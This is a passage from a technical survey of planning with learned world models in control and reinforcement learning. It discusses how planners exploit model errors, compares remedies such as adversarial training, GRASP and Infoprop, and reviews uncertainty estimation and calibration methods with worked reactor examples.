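where $z$ describes the current image, $a$ is the action, $z'$ describes the next image, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The perturbations $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ have a fixed maximum size. For each training example, the method shifts the inputs in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model to give the original answer anyway.

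The table gives success rates in percent over 50 problems per task. In PushT the planner pushes a T-shaped block into position, in PointMaze it steers a ball through a maze, in Wall it moves a point through a door, and in Reacher it controls an arm with two joints.

| Task | Gradient descent, original model | Gradient descent, online retraining | Gradient descent, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
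|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Missing data is probably not the whole cause. Online retraining adds exactly the states that the planner visits, yet it left success unchanged on PushT and Wall and did not shrink the gap. Adversarial training did shrink the gap, and it made the predicted cost a visibly smoother function of the actions. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that data coverage is "not necessarily the underlying cause" and that more data and computing power will not be enough to make gradient planning work.

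That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. On PushT, online retraining used 6,000 trajectories, against 20,000 for adversarial training. Online retraining also raised success by 20 points on PointMaze, so missing data did matter there. Wall is the fairest comparison, since both methods used the same 1,920 starting trajectories, although adversarial training went through them twice. With 50 problems per task, standard deviations reached 12 points. Adversarial training also widens coverage, because it trains the model on inputs close to the data. The results are good evidence that a model can stay exploitable after training on its planner's own trajectories, but they do not show that coverage is unimportant. Perturbing the image descriptions too much could also sharply reduce success on Wall.

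### Blocking the misleading slopes

Another remedy restricts which gradients the planner may follow, without changing the model. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) do this with GRASP, a planner introduced in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*. GRASP adjusts the intermediate states of a plan as well as the actions, and penalises any mismatch between a state and the model's prediction from the previous state. It therefore does not have to send every gradient through the whole chain of predictions, where small changes can grow enormously. In the reactor, for example, each extra step multiplies the steepest curvature of the ordinary planning problem by roughly $1.2^2$, or 1.44.

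Adjustable states give the optimiser a new way to exploit the model. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal and shifted them slightly along the gradient. The model then predicted that the system would reach the goal in one step with no action at all. GRASP prevents this by treating each state as a constant whenever it is an input to the model. It minimises

$$\sum_{t} \big\|\hat f(\bar s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1}\big\|^2 + \gamma \sum_t \big\|\hat f(\bar s_t, a_t) - g\big\|^2,$$

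where $s_t$ is an intermediate state, $g$ is the goal, $\gamma$ here is a weight, and the bar marks the states that count as constants. The second sum pulls every prediction towards the goal. Without it, the states would settle on whatever the current actions produce.

Psenka and colleagues prove that no differentiable objective can ignore the state slopes and still have exactly the physically consistent plans as its minima. GRASP therefore periodically runs a few steps of ordinary gradient descent through the whole chain. On PushT with a horizon of 40, it succeeded in 59.0% of trials. Restoring the state slopes reduced success to 46.6%, and removing the ordinary descent steps reduced it to 1.6%. At a horizon of 80, GRASP succeeded in 10.4% of trials and CEM in 2.8%.

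All of these figures measure success inside the learned model, so a plan that exploits the model's errors counts as a success. They show that GRASP solves the planning problem better at long horizons, but they don't measure whether its plans work outside the model.

### Sampling planners exploit errors more slowly

CEM does not use gradients, but it recentres its search on the best-scoring plans in every round, so favourable errors can accumulate. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested this by executing CEM's current plan after each round, without replanning. On Wall with DINO-WM, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after the standard 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that CEM had solved in at least one round.

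The team repeated the test on 13 combinations of model, task and planner, including MPPI. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. With CEM and DINO-WM on PointMaze, the final plans still solved all 50 of these problems, which fits Agrawal and colleagues' finding that CEM showed almost no gap on that task. But CEM was not as robust on Wall.

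Limiting actions to the range of the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52% to 37%, but it made no difference on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. On the cube task, the harmful plans consisted mostly of ordinary actions in sequences that the model mispredicted.

A more successful repair by Tian and colleagues uses a small extra network to infer the actions that would lead from each predicted state to the next. The planner then penalises plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the model. Tian and colleagues also found that the failed plans on Wall had been exploiting position labels in the training data that did not match the images. Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels gave 82%, so faulty data explained much of the problem in this case.

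### Disagreement over the cause

Planning can also fail because the search never finds a good plan. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure by having the model score a plan known to work. On a robot door-opening task, CEM chose a plan with a predicted cost of 0.79 and a real cost of 1.67. The model gave the working plan a cost of 1.00, so it ranked the two plans in the wrong order. On one PushT problem, the model scored both plans correctly, but CEM never sampled anything as good as the working plan. A failed search is less dangerous for a controller because the high predicted cost is a warning, whereas a plan that exploits a model error has a low predicted cost.

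Some researchers think that search failures are the larger problem. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned model with the real environment and kept CEM's budget the same. Results barely improved, and on one task they got worse. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) uses simple arithmetic to show how a perfect model can fail to help. Suppose that at each step one of ten actions moves the system forward and the other nine lead to dead ends. With 1,000 random plans, the chance that at least one plan succeeds is 63% over three steps and one in ten million over ten. CEM and MPPI can do better because they refine their samples, but longer plans are harder for them too.

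The optimiser's curse applies to $V$, the estimated cost or reward beyond the horizon, as much as to the dynamics. Chang and colleagues also found a case in which the main error was in $V$. They added MPC to MR.Q, a reinforcement learning method that normally acts without planning, and compared it with TD-MPC2, a similar method designed for planning. The two methods' dynamics models had comparable accuracy. Planning lowered MR.Q's score on all 12 simulated control tasks but raised TD-MPC2's score on 11 of them.

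Chang and colleagues propose that the cause is a mismatch in how MR.Q learns $V$. The planner chooses the actions in the data, but the training rule uses the value of actions chosen by a separate policy network. The data contain little information about those actions, so the estimates can be much too high, and the planner then favours plans with overestimated values. Using the lowest of ten value estimates largely corrected this. On the Gym set of simulated robots, MR.Q's normalised score was 1.46 without planning, 0.67 with planning and 1.54 with planning and the correction. On the DeepMind Control Suite, however, the corrected planner scored 0.81, slightly below MR.Q's 0.84 without planning.

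Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace a similar overestimate to short simulations. They studied methods that train a policy on a fixed dataset and on simulations of a few steps in a learned model. These methods usually penalise steps where the model is uncertain, because they assume model errors are the problem. When the team replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which have no errors and so receive no penalty, the score on one dataset from a simulated walking robot fell from 87.7 to 7.2. Scores fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets.

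Sims and colleagues attribute the inflated values to states that simulations can reach only at their last step. Training updates the value of a state only when a simulation continues from it, so these states keep arbitrary values. Training still uses those values to compute the values of other states, and the policy learns to head for states whose values are too high. In a small test environment with perfect dynamics, the team solved the problem by correcting the values of 0.4% of the states. On the standard benchmark, simulated rewards would have had to be around $10^8$ for dynamics errors to explain the inflated values, but they stayed below 10.

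This account does not apply to a planner that works without a learned $V$, and Sims and colleagues treat dynamics errors as a separate problem that may matter more on other tasks. It does change how to interpret a successful uncertainty penalty. The models tend to be uncertain far from the data, where $V$ also tends to be arbitrary, so a penalty meant for dynamics errors can suppress errors in $V$ by accident. If engineers then improve the dynamics model, the penalty shrinks and the errors in $V$ return.

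## Where uncertainty estimates come from and how they fail

A controller that shrinks, penalises or rejects doubtful predictions needs an estimate of how wrong each prediction might be. Engineers usually get one from a Gaussian process, an ensemble, a network with dropout, or a second model trained on the first one's errors. All of these methods infer the error from past data and assumptions about the system, because it can't be observed until the outcome is known. A planner can easily find plans for which those assumptions fail.

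### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a kernel $k(x,x')$, a formula for how strongly the unknown function's values at two inputs should correlate. In this subsection, $x$ stands for a whole input, meaning a state together with an action, and $f(x)$ is one component of the next state. From a set of noisy measurements, the method computes a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a variance

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} k_x.$$

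The matrix $K$ holds the kernel's values for all pairs of measured inputs, $k_x$ holds its values between $x$ and the measured inputs, and $\lambda$ is the assumed variance of the noise. The formula does not include the measured outcomes, so unless someone refits the kernel, $\sigma$ stays the same however badly the predictions turn out.

The choice of kernel therefore strongly affects $\sigma$. The popular squared exponential kernel has a length-scale, which is roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1 and there is one noise-free measurement. One unit from that measurement, $\sigma$ is 0.80 if the length-scale is 1, but only 0.20 if the length-scale is 5.

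For a safety guarantee, a controller needs a band that contains the real function at every input the planner might try:

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for all } x, \text{ with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prove that this holds for a factor that engineers can compute from the data:

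$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{\log\det(K + \bar\lambda I) + 2\log(1/\delta)}, \qquad \bar\lambda = \max(1,\lambda).$$

$R$ limits the size of the noise. $B$ is an upper bound on the norm of $f$ in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which measures the complexity of $f$. The RKHS is the space of functions built from copies of the kernel. With a prior standard deviation of 1, one copy of the kernel scaled to a height of 3 has a norm of 3. Functions with sharper features than the kernel have much larger norms or lie outside the space.

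In tests with 50 measurements and the correct kernel, $\beta$ was between 4.2 and 5.0, and the band contained the real function in every run. Fiedler and colleagues then generated functions with a length-scale of 0.2 and fitted them with a length-scale of 0.5, which is suited to smoother functions. At $\delta = 0.01$ the band should fail on at most 1% of data sets, but its failure rate was higher than 1% for 6 of the 50 functions. Assuming too short a length-scale does not invalidate the band. They also derived a band that allows for a wrong kernel. It contained every function, but its average width was about 95, while the functions' absolute values cannot exceed 2.

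Many implementations skip the calculation and set $\beta$ to a constant. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found values of 2, 3 and 4 in published work and pointed out that any such shortcut voids the guarantee. They tested $\beta = 2$ on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, using 10,000 data sets for each. On average, the band missed part of the function in 27% of runs, and the rate varied widely between functions. The measurements covered only a quarter of the range on which they checked the band. Far from the data, $\sigma$ is about 1 and the band extends only 2 in either direction, whereas a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10. This makes the test harsh, but a planner faces the same situation when it leaves the region covered by its training data.

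The team also ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system by trying only settings it can certify as safe. With $\beta = 2$, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function.

Computing $\beta$ properly requires a valid $B$. The 2021 paper left open how to derive one from engineering knowledge, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can yet do so reliably. Their alternative bases safety on a noise limit and a limit on how fast the function can change, like the stretch factor $L$. Engineers can sometimes get the second limit from physics or a detailed simulation.

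### Ensembles

The computing time of a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, and smooth kernels are a poor fit for systems with contact. For such systems, Chua, Calandra and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), used an ensemble of neural networks in a method called PETS. Each network takes a state $x$ and an action $u$, and outputs a mean $\mu^e$ and a covariance $\Sigma^e$ for the next state. Each trains on its own random resample of the data. With $E$ members, the combined prediction is the mixture

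$$\hat p(x' \mid x,u) = \frac1E \sum_{e=1}^{E} \mathcal N\big(x' \mid \mu^e(x,u),\, \Sigma^e(x,u)\big).$$

Its total covariance has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac1E \sum_e \Sigma^e}_{\text{predicted noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1E \sum_e (\mu^e - m)(\mu^e - m)^\top}_{\text{disagreement}}, \qquad m = \frac1E\sum_e \mu^e.$$

In an ensemble, the average of the members' predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between their predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five members predict reactor temperatures of 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.6 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average predicted variance is 0.010 and the variance between the predictions is 0.004. The total variance is therefore 0.014, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.12 degrees.

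Ensemble members are meant to converge to the same predictions where they have data and disagree elsewhere, as *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. But training does not force them to disagree anywhere. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on learned substitutes for engineering simulations, points out that measuring disagreement does not involve comparing a new input with the training inputs. Engineers have to test whether disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs.

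Ensemble members can also make similar predictions that are all wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten networks trained to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. Bands of two standard deviations should have contained about 95% of the true values, but they contained an average of 42.2% over five test crashes. In the worst case, they contained only 5%, because nine of the ten networks made nearly the same predictions and had the same bias.

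A missing input has a similar effect. Suppose an unmeasured valve raises the reactor temperature by 0.1 degrees per step when open and lowers it by 0.1 when closed, and that it was open half the time while engineers collected data. With enough data, every ensemble member learns the average effect, which is zero, so the members agree perfectly but are off by 0.1 degrees at every step. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) calls this model inadequacy and treats it separately from epistemic uncertainty, because more data does not reduce it.

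Sharing parts of a network between ensemble members limits their disagreement further. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the published ensemble of a world model for a four-legged robot. Its five members share most of their layers, so they can differ only in what they predict from those layers' output. Over 100 simulated steps, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but even one step ahead the errors were larger than the disagreement implied. A penalty with an adjustable weight can compensate if disagreement is off by a constant factor, but a safety margin needs an estimate of the right size from the start.

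These tests used recordings of one robot with one gait. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement ranked errors correctly only near the training data and became less reliable further away. Vakalis also tried a fixed score that combined disagreement with a measure of how close an input is to the training data, but it made the ranking worse in both transfer tests.

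Ensembles are still useful. Lutter and colleagues found that using five members doubled the reward of their deterministic models on the ball-in-cup task, and that disagreement between members rose at plausible moments, such as when a walking robot touched the floor. But on a simulated humanoid, the planner found actions that the model predicted would make the robot float in mid-air. They concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent model exploitation.

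### Dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step to keep the network from depending too much on any one of them. If units keep switching off at random after training, the same input gives a different prediction each time, and the spread of these predictions can serve as an uncertainty estimate. This approach requires only one network, so it takes less training and storage than an ensemble. Deep PILCO, a control method from 2016, estimated uncertainty this way.

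The spread of a network's predictions under dropout depends on the dropout rate, which the designer usually chooses. Suppose a network predicts a temperature of 3 degrees by adding 100 contributions of 0.03 each. With a dropout rate of 10%, and the surviving contributions scaled up to keep the average at 3, the standard deviation is 0.1 degrees. At a rate of 50%, it is 0.3 degrees. If the weights stay the same, more data doesn't change either figure, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulates.

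Dropout shares the ensemble's main weakness, since it does not compare a new input with the training inputs either. It can also reduce accuracy. In the bumper-beam study, the network with dropout had about twice the error of the typical ensemble member.

### Learned covariances

Another approach is to keep the predictor fixed and train a second model on its errors. For each recorded transition, engineers compute the error $r = x' - \hat f(x,u)$. The second model takes $x$ and $u$ and outputs a covariance $S(x,u)$, trained to minimise

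$$\sum \Big( r^\top S(x,u)^{-1} r + \log\det S(x,u) \Big).$$

A network can learn to predict the covariance of a model's errors from a loss with two terms, one penalising a covariance that is too small for the errors and the other penalising one that is too large. For a single state variable, the loss is lowest when the network outputs the average squared error in similar situations. With several variables, the covariance can also capture errors that occur together, for example in position and velocity. The errors should come from held-out data, because a model's errors on its own training data tend to be too small. Members of a probabilistic ensemble use the same loss to learn their means and covariances together.

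The choice of loss is easy to get wrong. In the robot model that Singh tested, each member drew a random prediction $\mu + s\xi$, where $\xi$ is standard normal noise, and trained on its squared error. The average of that loss is

$$\mathbb E\big[(x' - \mu - s\xi)^2\big] = (x' - \mu)^2 + s^2,$$

which is smallest at $s = 0$, however noisy the system is. The learned variances duly collapsed towards zero. The published method did not use them in its penalty, but a controller that read them as noise estimates would have been badly overconfident.

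Even with the right loss, the uncertainty estimate reflects how often each condition occurred in the data. Suppose the hidden valve was open 99% of the time during data collection. The predictor then learns to add 0.098 degrees per step, and the second model learns a standard deviation of 0.02 degrees. If the valve later stays closed, every prediction is too high by 0.198 degrees, or about ten standard deviations.

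Talvitie and colleagues built a similar task, in which an agent walks down a hallway and wins a prize if it arrives while a flashing light is at full brightness. Indicator lights at the end of the hallway all come on if it has won. The flashing pattern depends on the last two steps, but the model receives only the latest one, so it cannot predict a win and gives each indicator an independent one-in-three chance of coming on. With two indicators, it puts the chance of a win at 1 in 9. With ten, the chance is 1 in 59,049 and the variance of the predicted reward falls almost to zero, although the task and the missing information are the same. Planners that relied on this variance then did worse than a method that used no model.

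The same experiment also produced excessive caution. The flashing light was unpredictable at every step, but its brightness rarely mattered. A planner that summed the variances of all state variables therefore treated the model as unreliable almost everywhere and gained nothing from it. Talvitie and colleagues got better results by tracking the highest and lowest values possible under the model, although these ranges can become too wide.

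Far from the training data, a learned covariance may be unrelated to the model's error. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance takes arbitrary values there, which can disrupt planning. Designers often keep the variance between fixed limits, which rules out absurd values but does not make it accurate.

### Carrying uncertainty over several steps

A planner needs the uncertainty of a whole trajectory, so it has to carry the uncertainty at each step into the next. PILCO (2011), a method that learns a control policy with a Gaussian process model, does this by moment matching. If the current state is uncertain and the dynamics are nonlinear, the distribution of the next state is generally not Gaussian. PILCO computes the mean and variance of that distribution and replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

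Replacing a predicted distribution with a bell curve of the same mean and variance can overstate or understate risk. If the reactor will be at either $-2$ or $+2$ degrees with equal probability, the matching bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. It gives a 7% chance of exceeding the 3-degree limit, which cannot happen. If the reactor instead has a 5% chance of jumping to 10 degrees and otherwise stays at 0, the bell curve puts the chance of exceeding 9 degrees below 1 in 10,000, far less than the true 5%.

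PETS avoids the bell-curve approximation by using trajectory sampling. For each candidate plan, it starts 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by drawing its next state from one ensemble member's prediction. The plan's score is the average reward over all particles. In the TS1 variant, each particle picks a new member at random at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same member throughout. TS∞ makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty at the end, because particles with the same member differ only through predicted noise, while differences between the members' averages are epistemic.

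Chua and colleagues compared these variants with moment matching and with passing on only the average prediction, on four simulated tasks. The choice of model mattered more than the method of carrying uncertainty forward. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best overall, followed by single probabilistic networks, ensembles of deterministic networks, and single deterministic networks. Moment matching was competitive on low-dimensional tasks but unreliable on the half-cheetah.

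Lutter and colleagues later got equally good results from ensembles without predicted noise, as long as they trained the ensembles on several steps at once. They note that most such experiments use simulators with no randomness, and therefore no aleatoric uncertainty to capture. They suggest that predicted noise helps there partly because its lower limit makes the model harder to exploit.

Passing only the average prediction from one step to the next can make an otherwise useful ensemble's uncertainty estimates far too small. The robot model that Singh tested feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every member at each step, so the members' disagreement does not grow with the error. At 100 steps, the outcome fell within one standard deviation of the prediction in 4.6% of cases, compared with the 68% expected from a well-calibrated model. Letting each member continue from its own predictions,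 as in TS∞, raised this to 33%. Recalibrating by rescaling the spread separately for each horizon restored coverage at one standard deviation but not at two.

TS1 has a different flaw. It picks a new ensemble member at every step, which turns the disagreement between members into extra noise. The simulated system then looks more random than the real one, and the excess randomness accumulates with each step. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues identified this flaw in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and revisited it in their 2026 paper on model uncertainty.

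Suppose half the members predict the reactor's temperature 0.1 degrees too high at each step, half predict it 0.1 degrees too low, and none predicts any noise. After ten steps with fixed actions, the temperatures predicted under TS1 have a standard deviation of 0.92 degrees, although the reactor has no randomness. Under TS∞, every particle is 2.6 degrees too high or too low. TS1 therefore overstates the reactor's randomness and understates how far a persistent error could shift the forecast.

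### How Infoprop separates the two uncertainties

Frauenknecht and colleagues' remedy, Infoprop, treats the members' predictions as noisy observations of one true distribution. At each step, it first combines them into a single estimate of the real system's behaviour:

$$\bar\Sigma = \Big(\frac1E\sum_e (\Sigma^e)^{-1}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\Sigma\,\frac1E\sum_e (\Sigma^e)^{-1}\mu^e.$$

Members that predict less noise get more weight in the mean. The disagreement around that mean is $\Sigma^\Delta = \frac1E\sum_e(\mu^e-\bar\mu)(\mu^e-\bar\mu)^\top$. Infoprop then draws a next state $\hat s$ from a random member, as TS1 does, but pulls it back towards the combined mean:

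$$\tilde\mu = \bar\mu + G(\hat s - \bar\mu), \qquad \tilde\Sigma = (I-G)\bar\Sigma, \qquad G = \bar\Sigma(\bar\Sigma + \Sigma^\Delta)^{-1}.$$

The simulation continues from a state drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\tilde\mu$ and covariance $\tilde\Sigma$. If the ensemble members agree, $G$ is the identity and leaves the drawn state unchanged. The more they disagree, the more strongly $G$ pulls the state.

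Suppose the reactor does have random noise with a variance of 0.01 per step, the members predict that noise correctly, and their disagreement has the same variance. TS1 then simulates a variance of 0.02 per step, twice the real value. In Infoprop, $G$ is 0.5, so the pulled-back state varies by $0.5^2 \times 0.02 = 0.005$ and the new draw adds $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$. The total is 0.01, the same as the reactor's noise. Infoprop still tracks the epistemic part through $\tilde\Sigma$, which measures how much doubt remains about the real state. It adds up this doubt along the trajectory to decide when to stop simulating.

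Infoprop assumes that, wherever the controller uses the model, the ensemble members do not underestimate the real noise and their combined mean has no appreciable bias. Singh's collapsed variances violate the first condition, and the bumper-beam ensemble violates the second. A bias shared by all members does not appear in $\Sigma^\Delta$, so Infoprop cannot detect or correct it.

The gain is large where the conditions roughly hold. Frauenknecht and colleagues plotted one component of the state of the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, over 20 simulated steps, and Infoprop matched the real distribution much more closely than trajectory sampling did. Infoprop could also simulate up to 100 steps, compared with about 10 for earlier methods. Training was unstable on the humanoid, probably because of other parts of the learning algorithm. In a hardware test in their 2026 paper, a small unicycle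 robot trained with Infoprop clearly outperformed a nonlinear MPC controller after 11 minutes of real driving. These tests used Infoprop to generate data for training a policy, so they do not show how well it works when a planner searches the model at every time step.

| Method | Main assumptions | Overconfident when | Too cautious when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with $\beta\sigma$ | The kernel fits the system and $B$ is valid | The length-scale is too long, or a constant replaces $\beta$ | The band has to allow for a wrong kernel |
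| Ensemble disagreement | Members differ wherever data is lacking | Members share a bias, a missing input or network layers | One badly trained member inflates the spread |
| Dropout | The dropout rate reflects the lack of knowledge | The rate is too low | The rate stays high despite ample data |
| Learned covariance | Future errors resemble recorded ones | The situation is new or was rare in the data, or the loss is faulty | Irrelevant parts of the state are unpredictable |
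| Moment matching | A bell curve describes the outcomes | A rare outcome lies far from the rest | Outcomes form separate groups within the limits |
| Trajectory sampling (TS1) | Model errors act like fresh noise at each step | The error persists in one direction | Disagreement adds to the real noise |
| Infoprop | Members are unbiased and do not understate noise | Members share a bias or predict too little noise | Members predict too much noise |

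## What calibration gives a controller and what it does not

Engineers can check any of these uncertainty estimates against recorded outcomes. If a model's 90% intervals contain the outcome in 90% of recorded cases, and the same holds at every other stated probability, the model is calibrated on those cases.

### Quantiles, sharpness and the reliability curve

A probabilistic model predicts a distribution for the next state. For a single variable such as a temperature, let $F_X(y)$ be the stated probability that the outcome $Y$ will be at most $y$, given the input $X$. The predicted quantile $F_X^{-1}(p)$ is the value that the outcome should not exceed, with probability $p$. The model is calibrated if

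$$\Pr\big(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p)\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The probability on the left is an average over a set of cases, so a calibrated model can still be overconfident in some of them and too cautious in others.

A reliability curve shows how close a model comes to calibration. For each recorded case, engineers compute $F_X(y)$ at the actual outcome, then plot, for each $p$, the fraction of cases in which this value was at most $p$. A calibrated model gives a diagonal line. If a model's intervals are too narrow, too many outcomes land in the tails, so the curve runs above the diagonal at low probabilities and below it at high ones. The check requires cases not used to train or adjust the model.

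Useful predictions also have to be sharp, meaning their intervals are narrow. Suppose a reactor model ignores the current state and action and always predicts the distribution of last year's temperatures. It is perfectly calibrated over last year, but it gives the same forecast for every plan, so a planner can't use it to compare plans.

Training a model does not ensure that it is calibrated. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) describes a neural network whose 90% intervals contained only half the points in a time series. Its 99% intervals contained 90% of the points, so one simple repair was to relabel them as 90% intervals.

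### A 95% bound that holds 80% of the time

Miscalibration can change which action appears to meet a safety requirement. Suppose the reactor is at 2.75 degrees and would reach 3.3 without cooling. The cooling system can lower that final temperature by either 0.4 or 0.5 degrees, and the operators require a 95% chance of staying within the 3-degree limit. The model gives a 95% probability that the temperature will end up no more than 0.1 degrees above the prediction. With the weaker setting, the predicted temperature is 2.9 degrees, which seems to meet the requirement, so a planner that minimizes cooling chooses that setting.

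If the bound holds only 80% of the time, the reactor exceeds its limit in one step out of five instead of one in twenty. If the errors are normally distributed, the true 95% bound is 0.195 degrees above the prediction, and only the stronger setting, with a prediction of 2.8, meets the requirement.

### An early test in planning

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) added a recalibration step to planning with learned models. The method fits an increasing function $R$ that maps each predicted probability to the frequency observed on held-out data, then replaces $F_X(y)$ with $R(F_X(y))$. In the reactor example, $R(0.95)$ would be 0.80, so the recalibrated 95% bound would be further above the prediction. After each run, the method adds the new data, splits all the data into a training set and a calibration set, retrains the model and refits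 $R$.

Their first planning experiment involved stocking perishable goods. A network with dropout predicted daily demand for the 100 best-selling products of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. Each day, the controller sampled 5,000 random plans over a 5-day horizon, estimated each plan's expected reward from 300 simulated outcomes, and placed the first order of the best plan. The reward fell by one for each spoiled unit and each unit of unmet demand. For comparison, a simple rule kept stock at 1.5 times expected demand.

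| Units, average of ten trials | Calibrated model | Uncalibrated model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped | 332,150 | 319,692 | 338,011 |
| Wasted | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Out of stock | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Wasted plus out of stock | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

By these figures, calibration cut the total loss by 18%, although the paper's text gives 14%. It more than doubled waste but nearly halved shortages. The loss counts both equally, so the controller with the uncalibrated model had been ordering too little.

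The network in this experiment predicted customer demand, which the orders did not affect, and the stock followed from simple accounting. Even an unusual order therefore could not take the network into situations it had not been calibrated for.

The second experiment used a learned model of the controlled system itself. Malik and colleagues added a recalibration function for each state variable to the ensemble of Chua and colleagues, and refitted these functions after every trial. After about 180,000 time steps on the half-cheetah task, this controller came close to the best reward of a strong model-free method. They report that it needed 50% fewer samples than the previous leading approach. On two other simulated tasks, the recalibrated version did at least as well as the original.

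Some of the gain may come from more accurate predictions rather than better-sized intervals. Recalibration can also shift the centre of a prediction, and on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the recalibrated model was both more accurate and better calibrated early in training.

### What the theorem covers

Malik and colleagues also prove that a policy has the same value under any calibrated model as under the true dynamics. The proof defines calibration over the states that the policy itself visits in the long run and the actions it takes there, and it averages the value over those same states. It therefore does not show that the values match for every plan a planner considers, which would rule out model exploitation.

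Suppose a reactor exceeds its limit in 1% of steps after strong cooling and in 21% of steps after weak cooling. The current policy uses strong cooling 95% of the time, so its overall violation rate is $0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 21\% = 2\%$. A model that predicts a 2% risk after either setting is calibrated for this policy and gives the policy's violation rate exactly, as the theorem guarantees. But a planner that minimizes cooling while allowing a 2% risk will choose weak cooling every time, and the reactor will exceed its limit in 21% of steps.

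Refitting after each run would reveal this error only after the violations had occurred. The calibration data would also include outcomes only for the actions that the controller executed, not for the thousands of plans that the planner simulated and rejected.

### One plan out of a thousand

Selecting a plan causes problems even when every candidate's interval is calibrated. In the earlier example, 1,000 equally good plans have independent prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1. An interval of 1.96 on either side of each prediction has a 95% probability of containing the real cost, so about 950 of the 1,000 intervals contain it.

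But the planner picks the plan with the lowest prediction. That plan's interval contains the real cost only if none of the 1,000 errors is below $-1.96$, and the probability of this is

$$0.975^{1000} \approx 10^{-11}.$$

The chosen interval contains the true value 78% of the time with 10 plans and 8% of the time with 100. This rate falls much less when the errors are correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the chosen interval contains the true value about 84% of the time even with 1,000 plans.

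A safety requirement reduces the effect but does not remove it. In the earlier reactor example, all 1,000 plans would end 2 degrees above the limit. Suppose the planner now accepts only plans whose 95% upper bound is within the limit. Each plan has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of passing, so there is about a 1 in 8 chance that at least one passes, even though every plan would break the limit.

One remedy is to make the intervals wide enough to hold for all plans at once. In the cost example, each interval must extend 4.05 on either side, instead of 1.96, to give a 95% chance that all 1,000 contain the real cost. A Gaussian process band with a properly computed $\beta$ already gives this kind of guarantee, so the guarantee still applies to whichever plan the controller selects.

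### Calibration for decisions

Another remedy is a stronger kind of calibration. Kuleshov and Deshpande aim for distribution calibration, which requires that the outcomes of all cases with the same forecast follow that forecast. The 1,000 plans fail this test because those with unusually low predicted costs have actual costs as high as the rest. A model that passed would predict the same cost for every plan, so the planner could not choose one because of a lucky error.

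Distribution calibration can take an enormous amount of data, because the number of different forecasts may grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore ask only for what a decision-maker needs. Let $\ell(Y,a)$ be the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $Y$, and let $\delta$ be a rule that turns a forecast $\hat p(X)$ into an action. The forecasts are decision-calibrated for a set of losses and rules if

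$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\big] = \mathbb E\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\big]$$

for every loss and rule in the set, where $\hat Y$ is an outcome drawn from the forecast and $Y$ is the real one. The loss that the decision-maker expects from its chosen actions is then correct on average, which is exactly what the optimizer's curse prevents. If the set consists of the rules that are optimal for some loss in it, acting as if the forecast were true also does at least as well as any other rule in the set.

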